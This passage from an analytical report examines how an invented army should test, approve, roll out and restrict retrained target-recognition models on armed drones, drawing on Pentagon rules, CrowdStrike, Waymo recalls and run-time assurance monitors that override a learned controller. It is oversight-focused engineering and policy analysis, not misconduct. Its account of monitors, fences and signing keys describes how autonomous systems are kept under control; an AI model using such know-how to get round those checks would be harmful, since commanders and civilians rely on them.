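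One strength of the wording is that it sets the weapon senior officials approved, not last month's release, as the baseline for comparison, so a programme can't escape review by making a large change in 26 small steps. But this protection only works if somebody keeps making the comparison. Directive 3000.09 requires written records when a weapon avoids senior review because of how the army intends to use it, such as for local defence. It has no matching requirement when a programme decides that a modified weapon is still close enough to the approved one. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if someone asks.

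If an operator selects every target, the drones are semi-autonomous and retraining them never requires senior review. The ordinary duty to retest them still applies. Commanders must also make sure that nobody modifies an exempt weapon to operate outside its exemption without approval. This rule covers a change that lets the drones select targets themselves, but not one that makes them worse at recognising the targets they show to an operator.

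### Drones that learn in flight

Directive 3000.09 does not mention online learning, and its general rules lead to very different results depending on how one reads them.

If a drone's adjustments to its own parameters count as changes to the weapon, they need testing. With 200 drones learning separately, the army would have 200 versions by the end of the first day. At 15 days each, testing them would take 3,000 days, or more than eight years. The rule would in effect ban online learning for target recognition.

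Alternatively, reviewers could treat the learning method as part of the algorithm they approved. The weapon would then still count as the approved weapon however its parameters changed. But officials would be approving behaviour that nobody had yet observed, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's principle that AI systems should be tested throughout their lives.

The Department of Defense asks the military services to monitor weapons in use and notice when changes to "the system design or operational environment" call for more tests. A drone that adjusts its parameters in flight has arguably changed neither, so the rule may not require new tests. The rule also sets no deadline for testing a change, so it is unclear whether a drone could use what it has learned on the same flight.

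An army could avoid most of the difficulty by restoring the approved model after every landing and sending the new images to the developer. Each drone's model could then drift for only one flight, and the developer would incorporate anything worth keeping through ordinary retraining. This gives up most of the long-term benefit of online learning, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for a weapon. If the drones need to adapt during a single flight, officials have to decide beforehand how much adaptation to allow.

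### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with software that reads scans. In 2022 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, a plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make, how it will retrain and test the software for each one, and the benefits and risks it expects. Once the FDA has authorised a device together with its plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow the plan without applying again. The guidance allows for changes that the software makes automatically and for versions that differ between hospitals.

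Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the law's requirements) after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them at the first assessment. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it places no duty on the invented army. Its wording is still clearer than the Pentagon's, because it addresses continued learning directly and makes the exception for planned changes depend on a document that an assessor can read.

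Directive 3000.09 probably already allows such plans, since one of its criteria is whether a modified weapon falls outside "the scope of what was previously approved". Senior reviewers could spell out that scope. For the invented army, they might allow the developer to retrain the recogniser on new images of listed vehicle types, but not to add a new type of target. Before going on the drones, each version would have to keep its share of wrong flags below 1% overall and below 2% in each of fog, snow and dusk, using test cases that the developer never sees.

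The plan would save the officials' time but not much of the testers', who would still need many cases with snow to show that the error rate in snow is low. The plan would also change what people decide. Officials would choose the tests beforehand, and the results would settle whether version 8 goes into service, so nobody would judge the version as a whole. If the officials forgot to include buses in the tests, they might never notice.

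Hospitals have two advantages over armies here. A biopsy can later show whether the software read a scan correctly, while nobody may ever establish what a drone hit. An enemy, unlike a tumour, also alters its appearance to deceive the system, so the software change an army needs most urgently is likely to be one that no plan foresaw. A military plan would therefore need a fast route back to human reviewers, or commanders would be tempted to stretch its terms.

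### The X-62A test flights

Engineers have made large changes to an aircraft's software between flights. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force had modified for research. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. In September 2023 the aircraft flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

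The team didn't have to prove that each new version could be trusted on its own, because safety pilots were aboard and could switch the AI off, though they never needed to during the dogfights. The tests are therefore good evidence that engineers can revise an AI pilot quickly when a trained person is ready to take over, but much weaker evidence that 21 flights are enough to approve one without that person. The number of lines measures written code, and is a poor guide to how far the learned behaviour changed.

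The Air Force kept people aboard in the next stage. Frank Kendall, then its secretary, flew in the X-62A in May 2024, and the service began modifying other F-16s in Florida for similar tests. In 2025 Sweden's Saab and Germany's Helsing let an AI agent fly a Gripen E fighter, again with a safety pilot. But two American prototypes of uncrewed combat aircraft made their first flights that year. A remote operator can do some of the safety pilot's job if the link works. Tests, automatic limits on the aircraft, or restrictions on where it flies have to cover the rest.

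### Faster approvals in 2026

American policy has meanwhile moved towards more frequent changes. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed new software rules on 31 August 2026, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. The instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026), covers nearly all software in the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. This includes software built into weapons, but research projects are exempt until they go into acquisition or use.

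The Department of War tells developers to treat software as "never done" and testing and deployment as "continuous activities, not final gates". It also wants decisions made at the lowest practical level. These rules alone would leave no obvious point for anyone to approve version 8. But the same instruction requires measurable performance benchmarks for every AI capability, a check before deployment that the capability meets them, and continuous monitoring afterwards. The check is effectively a gate, and its strength will depend on the benchmarks, which the department leaves to its component organisations, subject to its wider AI policy. Version 8 would pass a benchmark of average accuracy despite its 50 new errors.

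It is also unclear whether retraining falls under the rule that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Officials wrote the rule mainly for AI coding tools, whose output a programmer can read. Retraining produces new parameters, which a person can approve but can't read, so the approval is only as reliable as the tests it is based on.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone weapons goes further in reusing old approvals. It bars repeated safety reviews where nothing material has changed. According to ExecutiveGov, it also requires approvers to use existing documents when another service or agency has already cleared a component, configuration, use, test result or safety measure, so that commanders facing the same threat get faster decisions. A joint task force will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments. The department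 also plans a single process to cut the wait for permission to operate tested systems on its networks from months to days or weeks, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*.

Much of this is sensible, since two services gain little by running the same test on the same jammer. But if the Army cleared version 7 of a drone detector at a desert base and the Navy wants version 9 for a harbour, the documents describe a different model in a different place. The shared store would be safer if every entry included the hash of the tested version and a description of the test conditions, so a commander could see at once what the clearance covers.

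The memorandum also lets officials grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. An approval that expires suits a changing system better than a permanent one. For example, if an approval of version 7 lapsed after 30 days, someone would have to look at whatever version was then in use. The danger is that officials will renew the approval automatically, without looking at the current version.

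Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected copy of the memorandum, dated 5 November, instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The record would represent the choice more fairly if it also included the risk of acting on an outdated test.

All these rules depend on somebody noticing when a system or its surroundings have changed. The GAO's October 2026 survey gives reason to doubt that somebody always will, since three of ten project officials didn't know whether continuous monitoring would follow deployment. KJZZ adds that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment, which is mildly reassuring because those teams at least know what to watch for. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI encourage monitoring, but they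 come from a memorandum and, as the GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out, lack the force of a department instruction. The September software rules have that force and require monitoring, so officials' answers might be better in a year.

The office that could help is short of staff. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and four parts of the department told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time. One such problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, is that offices interpret the same guidance differently. An Army office might then treat a retrained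 model as the system it had already approved, while a Navy office might send the same model back for tests.

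## Updates sent to a whole fleet

The invented army can install version 8 on all 200 of its drones within an hour of deciding to release it, whether or not that decision required a new approval. A large part of software's appeal is that one correction repairs every machine, but a mistake can also spread to the whole fleet before anyone has seen the new version in use.

### From a drone's images to the next version

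| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Ground crews send images from the drones to the developer | The unit that flew the drones |
| Retraining | The developer labels the images and trains version 8 | The developer |
| Testing | Testers compare version 8 with earlier versions | The test office |
| Packaging and signing | An engineer bundles the model with its settings and signs the file | Whoever holds the signing key |
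| Release | A server offers the file to the drones | The officer in charge of releases |
| Installation | Each drone checks the signature and loads the model | The unit's commander, if the drones allow it |

Mistakes can enter at the first step. If the drones save only the objects they flagged, a tank that version 7 missed won't appear among the new training images unless somebody finds it another way. The labels can also be wrong, because when nobody can establish what a drone hit, the person labelling the image may rely on version 7's classification. Version 8 then learns version 7's mistakes.

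Signing protects the file on its way to the drones. The engineer's computer calculates the file's hash and combines it with a secret number, the private key, to produce a signature. Each drone carries a matching public key. If $m$ is the file, $H(m)$ its hash and $s$ the signature, then

$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(m))$$

and the drone installs the file only if

$$\text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(m), s) = \text{true}$$

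If an enemy changes a single parameter in transit, the signature check fails. But a valid signature shows only who signed the file, not whether the model is any good. In 2020, hackers inserted malicious code into network software from the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the validly signed update.

A developer that holds the private key can put any version of the model on the drones, and the testers' objections have only as much force as the contract gives them. If the test office holds the key instead, the drones will refuse any model that the testers haven't signed. The army would then need someone in that office at all hours to sign urgent updates, because a unit may be losing drones to a fault that the developer has already fixed.

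A unit's commander probably knows the least about the model but the most about whether a battle is about to start, which is a good reason to let commanders postpone an installation. But if every unit postpones updates as it likes, the army will soon be flying several versions at once, and operators who move between units won't know which mistakes to expect.

Going back to version 7 also takes preparation. Many devices won't install a version older than their current one, because an attacker could otherwise bring back a fault that the developer had repaired. A drone built this way would block version 7 unless the developer signed it again under a higher number. Alternatively, each drone could keep the old model in memory and switch to it on command.

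### Why copies make the same mistakes

Suppose 200 human gunners each have a 1% chance of mistaking a combine harvester for a tank, and they judge independently. On average two will get it wrong, and the chance that more than ten do is less than one in 100,000. Now suppose 200 drones with the same frozen model all get the same view of the harvester, and there is a 1% chance that the model misjudges this view. The average is still two errors, but either all 200 drones make the mistake or none do.

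Real cases fall somewhere in between, because the drones see the harvester from different angles. If $N$ machines each err with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two machines' errors, the variance of the number of errors $X$ is

$$\text{Var}(X) = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

The standard deviation is 1.4 errors with no correlation, 6.4 with a correlation of just 0.1, and 19.9 with perfect correlation. An army that looks only at the average error rate will not see this difference, because the average is the same in all three cases.

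Several of Waymo's driverless taxis have made similar mistakes on the same day. On 19 April 2026, five drove past ramp-closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Unusual roadworks may explain part of the clustering. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but it would be odd for seven drivers from one taxi company to do so on the same day.

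People don't always err independently either. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes six vehicles passing a school bus in Austin one morning while its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. One was a Waymo and the other five were ordinary passenger vehicles. Some of the five drivers may have passed the bus because others had.

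An army could give half its drones a rival supplier's model so that the two halves make different mistakes, but this would probably help less than hoped. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 separately written versions of a program, all built to the same specification. Over a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some cases were hard for everyone. Two models trained on similar photographs of tanks are likely to share weaknesses too, and the army would have to test both.

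Shared mistakes do have one advantage, which is that a single correction removes them from every machine. Nobody can do that for 200 gunners.

### Trying the update on ten drones first

Suppose version 8 has a new fault that makes it err once in 1,000 decisions, counting each flagged object as one decision. As with tests before release, a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error requires about 3,000 decisions. The whole fleet makes that many in 2.5 hours, while a trial group of ten drones, at 60 decisions an hour, takes 50 hours.

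If somebody notices the error at that point and restoring version 7 takes two more hours, the whole fleet makes another 2,400 decisions, with an average of 2.4 further errors, while the trial group makes 120, with an average of 0.12.

The trial does not reduce the number of errors made before detection. Three thousand decisions contain about three errors whether 200 drones make them or ten, and both totals, 5.4 for the whole fleet and 3.1 for the trial group, include those three. The trial helps only by limiting further errors during the delay between the error and the reversal, so its benefit grows with that delay. If the army takes a week to establish that a burnt-out wreck was a harvester, the whole fleet makes about 200 further errors in that time, while the trial group makes ten.

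These figures also hold only if somebody checks every decision. If only one error in five is found, the trial group needs to make 15,000 decisions, which takes 250 hours. Version 9 then replaces version 8 less than four days later.

Meanwhile, the other 190 drones have to wait for version 8's improvements. Suppose each drone with version 7 misses one tank a day that version 8 would have flagged. Over 50 hours, waiting would mean nearly 400 more missed tanks and about two fewer wrong flags. On those numbers, a commander who wants to update every drone at once has the better argument.

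But the army doesn't know beforehand that the fault is this rare. If it updated every drone at once, a release that crashed on start-up would ground the whole fleet instead of ten drones. Serious faults also tend to show up quickly. A fault that spoils one decision in 20 has a 95% chance of appearing within 60 decisions, which the trial group makes in an hour. So the army could fly version 8 on ten drones for an hour, then on 50 drones for two hours, and then on all 200. If no error appeared in the 660 decisions made before the full release, the army could rule out, with 95% confidence, any new fault that affects more than about one decision in 220. The fleet would miss about 20 tanks because of the wait.

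This short trial seems a sensible default for an urgent update, but it only works if the trial drones operate in much the same conditions as the rest. The soldiers near those ten drones also bear more of the risk than anyone else, and the army should tell them this.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers with a file that contained no learned model. The company's Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of an attack, and its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two ways it updated the software. Releases of the program, including its AI models, went first to the company's staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two releases behind. Rapid Response Content, small files of suspicious patterns for the program to look for, skipped these stages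 to keep up with new attacks, and customers had no similar way to delay it.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of pattern whose definition listed 21 inputs, when the program supplied only 20. The test files had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the last position, so the program never tried to read the missing input. The first few pattern files that CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same wildcard and worked.

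On 19 July, a new file required a particular value in the 21st position of the program's list. The list was shorter than that, so the program read past its end and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of pattern in March and had run the July file through an automatic validator before release. But the validator was built on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be present, and CrowdStrike did not test the new file in the component that would read it. The company relied partly on "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and on the success of the earlier files. Officials who allowed version 8 because versions 5, 6 and 7 caused no trouble would be reasoning the same way.

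CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that the file affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That is an average of roughly 109,000 devices for each minute it was available.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but did not repair those that had. Falcon starts early when a computer boots, so an affected machine could crash again before it had downloaded the corrected file. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart such machines on a wired network, which connects sooner than wifi. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and an encrypted disk might also need a recovery key. About 99% of the Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the faulty release.

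If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and watched them for 78 minutes, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The company now releases this content in stages, pausing at each one to collect data, and lets customers decide where and when to install it. The program now also checks the length of the list.

The more useful precaution for the invented army may be a small separate program on each drone that reloads version 7 whenever version 8 fails to start. This program would not save a drone whose software crashed in flight, so the army should install and start updates on the ground.

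CrowdStrike was also lucky that its fault was obvious and had a specific cause. Millions of computers showed blue screens, and engineers could trace the crashes to the 21st input. A tank recogniser that had begun to confuse buses with tanks would keep running normally, so nobody would know to withdraw it within 78 minutes, as CrowdStrike did with its update.

### Driverless cars and school buses

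Waymo's school-bus recall is closer to that quieter kind of failure. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on. Neither part was alarming by itself, and the fault arose from how they worked together.

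The dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), another filing by Waymo:

- In mid-September, most of the fleet had the new release.
- On 22 September, a car made the first known error of this kind.
- In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events had become more common, and found the cause.
- On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule.
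- Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed it on the affected cars, 3,067 in all, in stages.
- On 2 December, a more senior safety board decided to hold a formal recall.

Fifty-six days passed between the first known error and the correction of the last car. In that time, the invented army would have released four more versions. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The August release took several weeks to reach most of the fleet, so Waymo had presumably run it on fewer cars for a while without noticing the fault. An error that occurs only around a stopped school bus can easily go unnoticed in a small group of cars. Correcting the fleet in stages also had a drawback, since the last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, when the installation was still under way.

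The fix may not have been enough. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that the Austin school district issued a 20th citation after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the fix was made. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour considerably and had received no citations since March.

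Not every later incident counts against the software. On the morning in Austin when six vehicles passed a bus, the Waymo stopped first and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

The construction-zone errors took longer to correct. The first was on 11 April 2026, and all the driverless cars had new software by 29 June, 79 days later. That recall covered 3,871 cars. Similar mistakes followed. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed motorway lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November, three of them three days after the company had narrowed its operations to avoid closures. California barred the cars from its motorways, and Waymo stopped using motorways across the country. On 20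 November it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo can restrict its cars much faster than it can change how they drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road. The same day, the company changed weather settings and maps across a fleet of 3,791 cars to make a repeat less likely, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Likewise, if an army's drones started attacking harvesters, the army could order every drone within an hour to hold fire over farmland, though it might take a fortnight to retrain the model. But a restriction can be too narrow, as it was with the three cars on 9 November.

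In all these cases, Waymo's own committees decided when to restrict or update the cars, though regulators could intervene afterwards. School bus cameras and police tickets helped by providing a good deal of evidence from outside the company, but drones over a battlefield have no equivalent outside sources.

### What a late update costs

In 1991, an update to the Patriot air defence system came too late. On 25 February, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the area did not fire. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) traced the failure to a small rounding error in how the computer measured time. The error grew the longer the system ran, and after 100 hours the radar was searching nearly 700 metres from the missile's actual position.

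Israeli users reported the problem on 11 February. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, and it reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

Most of that delay came from transporting the software to units in the field, not from caution about testing. If the Army had been able to send the software over a network, it could have run a 50-hour trial on a few batteries and still updated Dhahran a week before the attack. Restarting the computer would also have cleared the error. The Army warned units that very long running times could cause trouble, but it didn't say how long was too long.

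In the war in Ukraine, both sides adapt so quickly that a delay of a few days matters. Dave Tremper, then a Pentagon official responsible for electronic warfare, told a conference in April 2022 that SpaceX had defeated Russian jamming of its Starlink satellite terminals by changing a line of code the day after the jamming was reported. The terminals' users included Ukrainian drone units.

Weapons also become less effective quickly. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. The Washington Post, drawing on confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported that the rate fell below 10% over months.

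These cases concern terminals and shells. Neither army publishes release dates for its drone software, so outsiders can't easily tell how often they revise it. But Patt's figures give some idea of how much effectiveness an army could lose by waiting. A hit rate that falls steadily from 70% to 6% in six weeks halves about every 12 days. If the invented army's drones lost effectiveness that fast, they would lose about 11% of their remaining hit rate during a 50-hour trial and 58% during 15 days of full testing. If the same fall took six months, the losses would be roughly 3% and 18%. How much testing is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how fast the enemy adapts, which armies rarely know in advance.

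On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous systems for all the American services. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said in the speech, as reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The article also reports that drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

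The command doesn't exist yet. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November calls for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January. She writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. But the National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law, though the commander would need Senate confirmation and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The memo also says that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

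Putting fleets under a single command might make updates safer in one respect. If the Army and the Navy fly drones that run the same model and the Army finds a fault, one commander could ground both fleets or return both to the previous version without waiting for the two services to agree.

The plans include much less about who could hold an update back. The approved mission statement mentions building drones rapidly and adapting them, but not testing them. That may mean little, since mission statements are short and the Pentagon's testing rules still apply. The division of labour is more worrying, because the National Law Review lists a joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. The people judging whether version 8 is ready would then belong to the organisation under pressure to deploy it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would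 create a similar command and give it its own operational test authority.

Combining the two jobs would allow faults to be fixed faster, which could save lives in a war like Ukraine's. It would also remove one of the few people in the chain who can refuse an update without answering to whoever wants it. Congress could keep most of the speed by letting the command run its own tests, leaving the signing key with an outside test office, and requiring that office to decide on urgent updates within hours.

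## Setting boundaries in advance

Boundary setting relies on orders such as one to hold fire over farmland. This order works with any version of the model, because a drone can obey it without telling a harvester from a tank. If the commander gives the order before take-off, it still works after the enemy has jammed the link and the supervisor can no longer use the veto.

### Five kinds of limit

The commander of the invented army might send the drones into the valley with these limits:

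- Area: they may attack only inside the valley, which the order defines by coordinates.
- Duration: they may attack from 9 p.m. until 5 a.m.
- Number of engagements: each drone may attack once, and the whole fleet no more than 20 times.
- Type of target: they may attack only armoured vehicles.
- Conditions for stopping: a drone must break off and fly home if its battery runs low, if it loses track of its position, or if it receives a recall signal.

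Hardware also sets limits. Wood (2026) points out in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a weapon carrying a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't hit a city fifty miles away. A faulty software update can't loosen either limit.

Limits on area and duration make it less likely that somebody else turns up. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per square kilometre per hour, the chance that at least one enters an area of $A$ square kilometres within $T$ hours is

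$$1 - e^{-\lambda A T}$$

Suppose the valley covers ten square kilometres and $\lambda$ is 0.01, so that one vehicle arrives every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is about 10% during a one-hour operation and 55% over the whole eight-hour night. Halving the area lowers the chance as much as halving the time. But real vehicles don't arrive independently of each other. The shooting may send several families down the valley road at once, so an estimate based on quiet nights could be much too low.

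A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage from a mistake that every drone shares. If the whole fleet mistakes harvesters for tanks, it can make 20 wrong strikes instead of 200. Without radio links, though, the drones can't count each other's attacks, so the commander would have to enforce the cap by loading munitions on only 20 of them.

The limit on target type depends on how well the drones have learned to recognize targets, but the other limits can make up for some weaknesses in that skill. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery, and suggests keeping it away from farmland or using it at night. If the model that flagged nine tanks and ten tractors over farmland were used at 2 a.m., when only 20 of the 1,000 tractors were out, it would flag nine tanks and, on average, 0.2 tractors. The share of wrong flags would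 drop from more than half to about 2% without retraining. The commander would need to know when farmers work, however, because combine harvesters often run through the night at harvest time.

### A tank with its crew climbing out

A drone can check its position, the time, its battery level and how many attacks it has made by comparing each measurement with a numerical limit. The law of war also sets limits that need judgement. Soldiers must not attack civilians or enemies who are surrendering, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

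Suppose that at 3 a.m. one of the drones finds a tank that has driven over a mine. A track has come off, smoke is rising from the turret, and the crew are climbing out. An attack would be within every limit the drone can check, because the tank is inside the valley, the drone hasn't attacked anything yet, and the model has correctly identified the object as a tank, with a score of 0.97.

Whether the attack would be lawful depends on what the crew are doing. They remain lawful targets if they are leaving the tank to fight on foot. The law protects them if they clearly show that they are surrendering, or if wounds have left them unable to defend themselves, as long as they don't fight or try to escape. It also protects airmen parachuting from a crippled aircraft, but has no equivalent rule for tank crews. From 300 metres up in the dark, a man raising his hands can look much like a man pulling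 himself out of a hatch. A person watching might wait until the crew have gone. The tank may still be worth attacking then, because the enemy could tow it away and repair it.

The army could replace this judgement with an easier test, and forbid attacks whenever the system detects a warm object the size of a person within 20 metres of the vehicle. That would spare the crew whether or not they were surrendering. It would also rule out attacks on any tank with infantry beside it, and the enemy would soon learn to have a soldier walk next to each one. An army can often avoid a difficult judgement by adopting a rule stricter than the law, but it then has to forgo some lawful targets.

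Weighing civilian harm is harder to replace. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey argue in Asia Times that armed forces may put numbers on such decisions and make them look precise, though the legal judgement remains qualitative. Software might count the people in a farmhouse next to the tank, but the value of destroying a tank that can no longer move depends on the rest of the battle, which the drone can't see. A commander can make part of the judgement before take-off, for example by forbidding attacks within 200 metres of any building on the map. The drone can measure that distance, but it can't check whether the map is up to date.

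### How run-time assurance enforces a limit

Even a measurable limit needs something on board to enforce it. Developers can build the limit into the learned controller. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026), neural networks steered a simulated aircraft off its planned course to stay out of forbidden zones. But the limit is then part of software that the developer retrains every two weeks, and somebody has to confirm after each retraining that it still holds.

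The alternative is run-time assurance, in which a simple, separately checked component monitors a complex one and takes over when the complex one is about to break a limit. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, traces the pattern to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. Aerospace engineers have since adapted it for aircraft and spacecraft.

On one of the army's drones, it would work like this:

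1. The learned controller, which nobody trusts to respect the fence, proposes a command, such as flying east at full speed.
2. A monitor predicts where the drone would be a moment later if it carried out the command.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the drone inside the fence from there.
4. If it could, the drone carries out the command. If not, the backup takes over, brakes and turns the drone round.

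The monitor repeats this many times a second. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives the switching rule in a form close to this:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{learned}} & \text{if } \phi(x, u_{\text{learned}}) \in C \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the drone's current position and velocity, $\phi$ predicts its position and velocity at the next check, and $C$ contains every combination of position and velocity from which the backup can keep the drone inside the fence. A drone hovering 20 metres from the fence belongs to $C$, but one flying fast towards the fence from the same spot does not, even though it is still inside. The rule switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the drone inside the fence.

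*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that engineers can calculate $C$ before the flight, or the monitor can simulate the backup's path at each check. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) proposes a more permissive design, in which the main controller may leave the backup's safe region if it first shows that it can do so safely. This design requires the controller to compute more in flight.

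The backup doesn't need the learned controller's abilities, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to the approach. It can be a short program that only brakes, turns and flies home, so engineers can check it thoroughly.

Designers must also decide when to return control to the learned controller. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) distinguishes designs that may switch back and forth frequently from latched ones, in which the backup stays in charge until the drone meets specified criteria. A latched design seems better for an armed drone, because if the learned controller keeps heading for the fence, something is probably wrong with it and the drone should return home.

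Run-time assurance has a large advantage for a fleet whose model keeps changing. The monitor and the backup can stay the same when version 8 replaces version 7, so officials who approved the fence don't have to approve it again every 14 days. But all 200 drones carry the same monitor, so one bug in it could remove the fence from the whole fleet at once.

### Where the drone has to brake

A geofence is a boundary on a map that software stops a machine from crossing. Suppose the drones can hover, and one of them flies straight at the fence at speed $v$. If the monitor and the motors take $t$ seconds to react, the backup can slow the drone by $a$ metres per second every second, and the position could be wrong by $\varepsilon$ metres, the backup has to take over at a distance of at least

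$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + \varepsilon$$

At 30 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second, the drone covers 15 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 90 metres. With 10 metres added for position error, the backup has to take over 115 metres from the fence. At half the speed, 40 metres is enough. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so it has to turn. At 30 metres a second, with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, its turning circle has a radius of $v^2/a$, or 180 metres. With the same reaction time and position error, it needs to begin the turn 205 metres from the fence.

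These margins keep the aircraft inside the valley but not its munitions. If a missile takes eight seconds to reach a tank moving at 10 metres a second, the tank can travel 80 metres, so a drone could fire at a tank 20 metres inside the fence and hit it 60 metres outside. If fragments are dangerous up to 50 metres from the explosion, the monitor should block any shot at a moving tank less than 130 metres from the fence.

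Time limits must also leave the drone enough time to return. A drone 20 kilometres from base needs more than 11 minutes to fly home at 30 metres a second, so if it must be back by 5 a.m., it has to leave by about 4.48. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier systems for cars mainly dealt with immediate dangers, such as collisions or leaving the road. It adds a check on whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission within its remaining budget and without entering a restricted region. For the army, this check would catch an order to inspect one more wood if following it was safe for the next minute but left the drone unable to get home without crossing a forbidden area.

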